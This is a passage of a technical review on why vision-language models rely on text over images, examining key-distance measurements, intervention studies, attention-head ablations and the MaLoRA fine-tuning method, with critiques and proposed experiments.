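In published measurements, text receives more attention in later layers, where image and text keys are closer together. If separated keys caused the attention bias, the bias should instead be strongest where the keys are furthest apart. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the JS divergence that Zheng and colleagues measured falls from at least 0.8 in the first layer to below 0.5 in the last, and MMD also falls. Across the same layers, the attention text receives rises in both models, whether measured in total or per token.

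The comparison between the two models is less clear. LLaVA has the larger average MMD, at 0.56 to Qwen's 0.26, but Qwen has the higher late MDI, at 33 to LLaVA's 16. Text's total share of late attention gives the opposite order to MDI, at 72 per cent in LLaVA and 46 per cent in Qwen. If Qwen's prompts really had 1,280 image tokens, its late MDI would also be lower than LLaVA's. With only two models, agreement or disagreement in rank is weak evidence.

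Attention depends on the number of tokens, the spread of their scores, and only the part of the gap between image and text keys that lies along the queries, so it need not change in step with the size of the gap. For example, the gap could shrink with depth while the queries turned towards what was left of it, or while the text scores became more varied. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) derived the same kind of split in *Allocation Before Ranking* for models that take sound and video, without assuming that the scores are roughly normal.

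In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which handles text, images, sound and video, both the gap between audio and video keys and the number of tokens affected the share of attention each modality received. All 645 queries that Guo and colleagues examined in layer 3 were closer in direction to the average audio key than to the average video key, even though the questions required the video. Replacing the sound with silence or noise almost removed audio's advantage in attention. Keeping fewer video tokens raised audio's share by 9 percentage points, while varying which video tokens were kept changed it by at most 0.4 points.

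These results show that an offset between keys can favour one modality. The favoured modality does not have to be text, since the results involve sound and video.

The comparison across layers is therefore evidence against the simple claim that a larger distance between keys means more attention for text. Key separation may still contribute, because Zheng et al. and Wu et al. used different benchmarks, layers and numbers of tokens, and the key distances don't account for rotation or differences between heads, both of which affect attention.

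A fairer comparison would use the same prompts to measure both the distance between image and text keys and the share of attention in each head. If the distance predicted attention only through its component along the queries, this would support the mechanism behind the second and third premises, but it would also show that MMD and JS divergence are the wrong measures of that mechanism.

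## What changes when the input, the attention heads or the keys are altered

To test whether a model neglects the picture, researchers change the prompt, switch off attention heads or move the keys, and check whether the answers change. This is more direct than measuring attention shares, which cannot determine this.

### Text that contradicts the picture

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, asked ten models questions about pictures and gave them a short text with each question. The text was a description that led to the right answer, a description that led to a wrong one, or an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for most questions. The prompt warned the models that the text could contain errors.

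The researchers also recorded each model's answers from the picture alone and from the text alone. Where these differed, the researchers checked which one the model gave when it had both. The text preference ratio is the share of text answers among those that matched either source. The table shows results with misleading text. The accuracies are for VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs.

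| Model | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, misleading text | Text preference: photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 68% | 83% | 68% | 23% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |

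LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a 2024 model, clearly relies on text. But in Qwen2-VL-7B the ratio ranged from 3 per cent for recognising the brand behind a web page to 70 per cent for mathematics. A fixed gap between image and text keys would not explain why the same model ignores the text in one task and follows it in another.

The ratio also leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B must have given some of these on VQAv2, because its accuracy fell by 35 points while its ratio was only 29 per cent. Differences in wording may be one reason, since only exact matches counted.

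Following the text can also help. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 79.5 to 92.3 per cent when it was given the correct description. A model that cannot tell correct descriptions from incorrect ones will gain accuracy when the description is correct and lose it otherwise.

When Deng and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image rather than the text, its average ratio fell only from 16.8 to 14.2 per cent. Text had more influence when it resembled the question. In Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, putting the text before the image raised the ratio for all three kinds of text, so order matters as well as modality. Models also tended to follow whichever source produced the more confident answer when presented alone, which looks more like weighing evidence than a fixed preference for text.

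Fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples had a much larger effect. The examples were ordinary picture questions, text-only questions, and picture questions with correct, misleading or irrelevant text. Accuracy with misleading text rose from 28.7 to 71.3 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 50.8 to 82.7 per cent in Qwen2-VL-7B. In both models, accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points without added text and by 5 to 6 points with correct text.

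The architecture stayed the same apart from the small fine-tuning update, so this is evidence against the fifth premise, that the architecture causes text bias. It does not rule out a role for the keys, because the training could have moved them. The researchers also try to prove that an excess of text in the training data causes the bias. They derive an upper limit on a model's expected error that is higher for multimodal data when text dominates the training, but a higher limit does not mean that the error itself is higher.

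### Pictures that contradict stored knowledge

When a picture conflicts with what a vision-language model learned in training, the model often answers from the picture. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, recoloured pictures of everyday objects and asked five models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, what colour each object usually is. The right answer for a strawberry is red, even if the picture shows a blue one. Accuracy was 92 to 96 per cent with the normal colours and 18 to 56 per cent with the altered ones, because the models often reported the colour they were shown.

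*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) used pictures with one unexpected object, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. It counted only cases where the model preferred the expected answer without the picture. When shown the picture in those cases, eleven open models chose the answer it supported 64 to 82 per cent of the time.

In the seven models tested with blurred pictures at a fixed input size, the strongest blur lowered the rate by 20 to 48 points. Restoring only the unexpected object in a blurred picture raised the rate by 10 to 35 points in all nine models tested, while restoring an equal area elsewhere made little difference. The answers therefore depended on the relevant part of the picture.

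The fourth premise, that the models' answers neglect the image, is too general to fit these results. LLaVA-NeXT-7B usually followed a false statement in the prompt, but it also usually reported the colour of a recoloured object when it should have ignored that colour. Key separation is a less natural explanation for the second kind of conflict, between the image and stored knowledge, because stored knowledge is not a passage in the prompt and has no keys of its own.

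### Words replaced by pictures

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) took 1,516 questions from MMLU, a text-only test, and replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" with generated pictures, 4.6 per question on average. This changed the format of the information without adding a conflict between image and text. All 42 models did worse with the pictures. The drop ranged from 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points and averaged 19.6.

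The researchers restored the original words and put blank white pictures of the same size at the start of the question. Accuracy stayed within one point of the text-only result in all nine models they tested, so the extra length from many additional image tokens does not by itself explain the drop in accuracy.

In another control, they replaced each word with a picture of the written word. These are the results for three of the nine models:

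| Model | Text | Pictures of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

In seven of the nine models, 73 to 95 per cent of the loss appeared only when the picture showed the thing instead of the word for it, so the main difficulty seems to be recognising what the picture stands for. Pictures of words and photographs both enter the language model as image tokens, so they should have caused a similar loss if separated keys kept the model from using those tokens. However, Hua and colleagues did not measure keys, and the keys of pictured words may be closer to text keys than those of photographs are.

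LLaVA-OneVision-7B and the small InternVL3-1B lost almost as much when the image showed words as when it showed things. A general failure to use image tokens could explain this, but so could poor reading of the words in the images.

Ambiguous pictures probably account for some of the gap. Two people choosing the intended concept from four options were right 92 and 89 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent from one picture to the next, they would recognise every picture in a typical question only about 64 per cent of the time.

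The format of the training data also affected the gap. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B on two versions of the same material, one with words only and one with some words replaced by pictures. The gap was 23.2 points without either version, 26.8 with the text version and 16.7 with the picture version. As in the fine-tuning with misleading text, changing the data was enough to change how well the model used images.

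### Heads that follow a false premise

Changing the input shows whether the picture affects the answer, but not which parts of the model are responsible. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL families to find the attention heads that make a model accept a false premise in a question, such as the presence of an object that is not in the picture.

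Their method, path patching, compares two runs on the same picture, one with the misleading question and one with a neutral question. The researchers repeated the misleading run with the output of one head copied from the neutral run, and measured the change in

log p(answer that fits the false premise) − log p(correct answer)

averaged over 256 examples. If copying the neutral output lowered this value, the head had been pushing the model towards the false premise, and they called it a driving head. If it raised the value, they called it a resisting head.

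In all five models, the driving heads had a larger total effect than the resisting heads, by a factor of 1.5 on average. Their effect was also more spread out. The five strongest driving heads accounted for 14 per cent of the driving effect, while the five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27 per cent of the resisting effect.

Switching off 50 driving heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B reduced the rate at which the model followed the false premise from 44 to 22 per cent. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off 30 reduced the rate from 29 to 23 per cent. Switching off resisting heads raised the rate, and switching off random heads made little difference. The random heads came from all layers, but the driving heads were concentrated in the middle and deep ones, so random heads from the same layers as the driving heads would have been a stricter control.

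These experiments show that particular heads contribute to text reliance, but not that their keys are the reason, because switching off a head removes everything it carries from both the image and the text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) describes a finer method, which separates each head's contribution into an image part and a text part and suppresses only the text part when the two push the answer in opposite directions. This method is closer to what is needed to test key separation, because an offset between image and text keys would change the balance between the two parts.

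Lietzow and colleagues found that when a picture conflicted with a model's stored knowledge, 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of attention heads were responsible for most of the answers based on that knowledge. Without these heads, 68 to 96 per cent of those answers switched to the colour in the picture. When the question asked about the picture itself, only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of answers changed.

Vankadaru and DuTell switched off the 20 heads that contributed most directly to the answer matching the picture. In seven of the eight architectures, this reversed 4 to 25 per cent of the answers that had followed the picture. Amplifying the same heads threefold restored the picture-based answer in only 12 to 33 per cent of the cases where the model had answered from stored knowledge. In three LLaVA models, steering attention left accuracy on conflicting natural photographs essentially unchanged. More attention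 to the image therefore does not necessarily make the answer follow it.

### Heads that carry information from the image

Heads can also matter in ordinary questions with no conflict. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. They blocked the image information in a head by replacing its image keys and values with average ones.

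When the researchers blocked one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80 per cent of cases no head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the effect, probably because other heads could compensate. They therefore blocked many random combinations of heads and fitted a linear regression to predict the correct answer's score based on which heads were intact. Each head's coefficient estimates its contribution. In every model, the regression explained more than 77 per cent of the variation on average.

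A head's contribution to the answer did not correlate significantly with its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. The important heads were mostly in the middle and late layers.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that most heads gave the image little attention, but a few consistently attended to the object named in the text. Using the attention of just three of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads, they located the right object in 86.5 per cent of examples from RefCOCO, a test of matching descriptions to objects. Shikra-7B, a model fine-tuned for such tasks, scored 87.0 per cent. Locating an object is only part of answering a question about an image, so this result does not show that three heads are enough to answer one.

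### What specialised heads mean for pooled key distances

If a few heads do most of the visual processing, a key distance pooled over a whole layer may hardly reflect them. Suppose the squared distance between the average image key and the average text key is 10 in 31 of the 32 heads in a LLaVA layer, and zero in the one head that locates objects. The squared distance for the whole layer is then 310. If that one head's squared distance were also 10, the layer's would be 320, and the distance itself would be only 1.6 per cent larger. Reducing the keys to 50 principal components could remove this difference entirely.

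Qwen2.5-VL-7B has only four key heads per layer, so each has more influence on the pooled distance. But because seven query heads share each key head, a query head that attends to the image can have the same key distance as six that attend to text.

Comparing query-key scores head by head would avoid both problems, especially if it gave more weight to heads whose image information affects the answer. A method like the regression of Kim and colleagues could estimate that effect.

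### Attention in the right place and a wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured attention in models from several families, using pictures in which people had marked the region containing the evidence. The deeper layers attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the picture, even when the answer was wrong. This suggests that low attention to the image does not cause most errors, because a model would then usually attend to the wrong place, or to no place in particular, when its answer is wrong.

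*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes similar examples in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In its final layer, the model attended to the relevant details of altered flags, car logos and three-legged animals, but it gave wrong answers.

A model can attend to the right region of an image and still misinterpret it, for example by misreading a number. These results suggest that many errors arise after the model has attended to the relevant evidence, so raising the image's share of attention would not necessarily correct them.

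Liu and colleagues used the attention of the deeper layers to highlight the likely evidence in the picture, then asked the question again. This improved accuracy across LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. But Vankadaru and DuTell found that sharpening the unexpected object or raising its contrast did not help any of nine models, and cropping the picture to the object reliably made seven of them worse. The results may differ because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Highlighting can help a model find a small detail, but it may not help when the object is already clear and conflicts with stored knowledge.

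### How MaLoRA changes the keys

None of these interventions acts on the distance between image and text keys. Zheng and colleagues designed MaLoRA to act on that distance during fine-tuning. It extends LoRA, which leaves a model's original matrices unchanged and learns a small correction to each one, formed by multiplying two narrow matrices. Zheng and colleagues used rank 16, which gives the correction to one of LLaVA-1.5-7B's key matrices about 131,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

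MaLoRA learns two corrections for each key matrix, one for image tokens and one for text tokens:

key = Wx + α[g × image correction + (1 − g) × text correction]

where α is a fixed scale and g is a number between 0 and 1. A small network called the gate computes g from the token's hidden state. The researchers train the gate to output 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens. Early in training they use the true labels in the formula, and then gradually switch to the gate's own output.

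The training minimises the sum of four losses, three of them multiplied by adjustable weights:

1. The task loss rewards correct answers.
2. The MMD loss is the squared MMD between image keys and text keys, so reducing it brings the two distributions closer.
3. The Gram loss keeps the dot products between image keys close to their original values. It is meant to preserve the structure of the image keys while they move.
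4. The gate loss penalises the gate for confusing image and text tokens.

The MMD and Gram losses can conflict. Rotating all image keys around the origin leaves their dot products unchanged, but shifting them all by the same vector does not. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0. Adding (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), with a dot product of 12. The Gram loss therefore penalises shifting the image keys, which is the simplest way to remove an offset between them and the text keys, although the text keys remain free to move.

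### What MaLoRA achieved

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B separately for each of 14 benchmarks. MaLoRA scored best or tied for best in all 42 combinations of model and benchmark. It beat plain LoRA by an average of 1.1 points with LLaVA, 1.4 with Qwen2.5-VL and 1.7 with Qwen3-VL.

The image and text keys moved closer together, but most of the gap remained. In the early layer, MMD fell by 0.03 to 0.18 from starting values of 0.44 to 0.93, and JS divergence fell by 0.04 to 0.17. Larger drops in MMD did not accompany larger benchmark gains. Early-layer MMD fell by only 0.03 in Qwen3-VL, which gained most, and by 0.11 and 0.18 in the two Qwen2.5-VL models, which gained less, though three models are too few for a firm conclusion. The distances were compared only with those in the original models, so it is unclear how much plain LoRA would have changed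 them.

In LLaVA, attention from text to image rose most in the early layers. Kim and colleagues found that heads in these layers contribute little to the answer, even though they attend strongly to the image.

The researchers also tested MaLoRA on Deng and colleagues' questions with irrelevant text. On photographs and documents, it scored 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points higher than plain LoRA. On web pages, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL rose from 1.6 per cent in the original model to 2.5 with LoRA and 5.2 with MaLoRA. These web-page scores are suspiciously low, because the averages that Deng and colleagues report imply that the older Qwen2-VL-7B scored at least 59 per cent on the same kind of question. The two studies probably scored the answers or set up the task differently.

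Irrelevant text mainly tests whether a model can ignore a distraction. The misleading text would have been a better test of text reliance, but Zheng and colleagues report no results for it.

### What the gains show

The main question is whether MaLoRA helps because it brings image and text keys closer together. LLaVA and Qwen3-VL were trained on WeMath with every combination of the three additional losses.

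| Additional losses | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | 35.00% | 68.10% |
| MMD | 36.67% | 68.16% |
| Gram | 36.15% | 68.74% |
| Gate | 36.78% | 69.88% |
| MMD and Gram | 36.32% | 68.62% |
| MMD and gate | 36.61% | 70.00% |
| Gram and gate | 36.67% | 69.66% |
| All three | 36.84% | 70.75% |

All 16 scores are multiples of 1/1,740, which suggests a test set of 1,740 questions. On Qwen3-VL, the MMD loss alone therefore added one correct answer over plain LoRA, the gate loss alone added 31, and all three losses together added 46.

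On LLaVA, the MMD loss alone added 1.67 points, but the other two losses had similar effects on their own. The first row has the same scores as plain LoRA, so it probably lacks the separate corrections for image and text. If so, the 1.67 points include the benefit of the second correction as well as any benefit of closer keys.

A more informative test is to add the MMD loss to combinations that already include another loss. On LLaVA, this changed the score by −0.17, +0.17 and +0.17 points. On Qwen3-VL, the changes were −0.12, +0.12 and +1.09 points. The last change amounts to 19 questions, and the others to only a few each. With 1,740 questions, the sampling error of a single score near 70 per cent is about 1.1 points.

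Zheng and colleagues report no results for a model with both corrections and none of the additional losses. MaLoRA also trains slightly more parameters than LoRA, 2.80 per cent of the model's size compared with 2.49 per cent. They recognise this problem and promise a control with equal numbers of parameters in the appendix, but the appendix of the 2026 version does not contain one.

In a search for good loss weights on MMStar, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL with 27 combinations of weights. Raising the MMD weight from 0.05 to 0.30 increased the average score from 72.7 to 73.3 per cent. The scores are consistent with a test set of 300 questions and, if so, the difference is about two questions.

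The best of the 27 combinations scored 75.0 per cent, the same score the researchers report for MaLoRA in their main results. Choosing the weights and reporting the result on the same test makes the gain look larger than it is. The average of all 27 combinations was 73.0 per cent, which reduces the advantage over plain LoRA (70.3 per cent) from 4.7 points to 2.7. The researchers do not describe a similar search for plain LoRA.

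MaLoRA may also help by limiting the damage from fine-tuning. Its four largest gains over plain LoRA on Qwen2.5-VL were on MMStar, MathVision, DynaMath and MMBench-EN, and on three of these, plain LoRA scored below the original model. On MMStar, for example, the original model scored 65.7 per cent, LoRA 61.7 and MaLoRA 66.7. The Gram loss ties the image keys to the original model, so it could prevent some of this damage without making the model rely more on images.

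A transfer experiment also fits this explanation. LLaVA scored 61.0 per cent on questions about book covers before it was trained on mathematics problems alone, and afterwards it scored 58.3 per cent with LoRA and 58.8 per cent with MaLoRA.

The two Qwen models also gained only 0.04 to 0.37 points over plain LoRA on the five benchmarks that ask about documents, charts or signs. A model has to read the image to answer these questions, so a method that corrected image neglect should have helped more here. However, these tasks had much more training data than most of the others, and several scores were already high, so there may have been less room for improvement.

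### Separate parameters for image tokens

When its gate works correctly, MaLoRA gives image and text tokens different key matrices. This could help even if image and text keys stayed far apart, because a separate matrix can align image keys more closely with the queries without making them resemble text keys.

CogVLM, a vision-language model from 2023, gives image tokens their own query, key and value matrices and their own feed-forward network in each layer. Its training does not include a loss that brings image and text keys together. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, CogVLM scored 92.8 per cent on RefCOCO, ahead of Shikra and the other fine-tuned vision-language models listed. But it has 17 billion parameters and was trained differently, so the score does not isolate the benefit of separate matrices.

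Zheng and colleagues describe LACING as using separate attention branches for image and text. If each branch has its own softmax, the offset between image and text keys cancels out. LACING also adds learned visual prompts, retrains the whole model and changes how it generates answers, so its benefits may not come from the separate branches.

These designs suggest a simpler explanation for MaLoRA's gains, which is that image tokens benefit from parameters of their own. To test it, researchers could train four versions with equal numbers of parameters:

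- plain LoRA with a higher rank
- separate corrections without an MMD loss
- separate corrections with the MMD loss between image and text keys
- separate corrections with an MMD loss between two random groups of tokens

If only the third version improved text reliance, the improvement would be due to aligning the image and text keys. If the second version improved it as much as the third, separate parameters would be enough to explain the improvement.

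### An experiment that isolates the offset

A still more direct test needs no training. For each head, researchers would take the average image key and the average text key after rotation, from prompts with the same layout. They would then add the difference, v, to every image key in new prompts, so that the two averages coincide. For each query q,

new image score = old image score + q·v / √d

All image scores for that query change by the same amount, so in that head the relative attention among image keys stays the same and only the balance between image and text changes. If the image receives 30 per cent of a head's attention, raising its scores by 1 increases its share to 54 per cent, and lowering them by 1 reduces it to 14 per cent.

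Experiments need to vary the distance between image and text keys separately from the change in attention scores. One control would move the image keys towards the text keys in directions as close to perpendicular to the queries as possible, which would reduce the distance but leave attention almost unchanged. Another would add a vector along the queries that changes attention as much as v does, without bringing the average image and text keys together. A third would shift the keys by a random vector of the same length as v, to show how much damage comes from changing the keys at all.

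The researchers would measure attention and answers on the same questions, including ones with misleading text, recoloured objects and pictures of words. They would repeat the test in the heads that carry image information and in random heads from the same layers. If removing the offset raised attention to the image and made the model follow misleading text less often, the offset would be a cause of the model's reliance on text. If the control along the queries had the same effect, the distance itself would not matter. If attention to the image rose but the answers stayed the same, the argument's fourth premise would fail.
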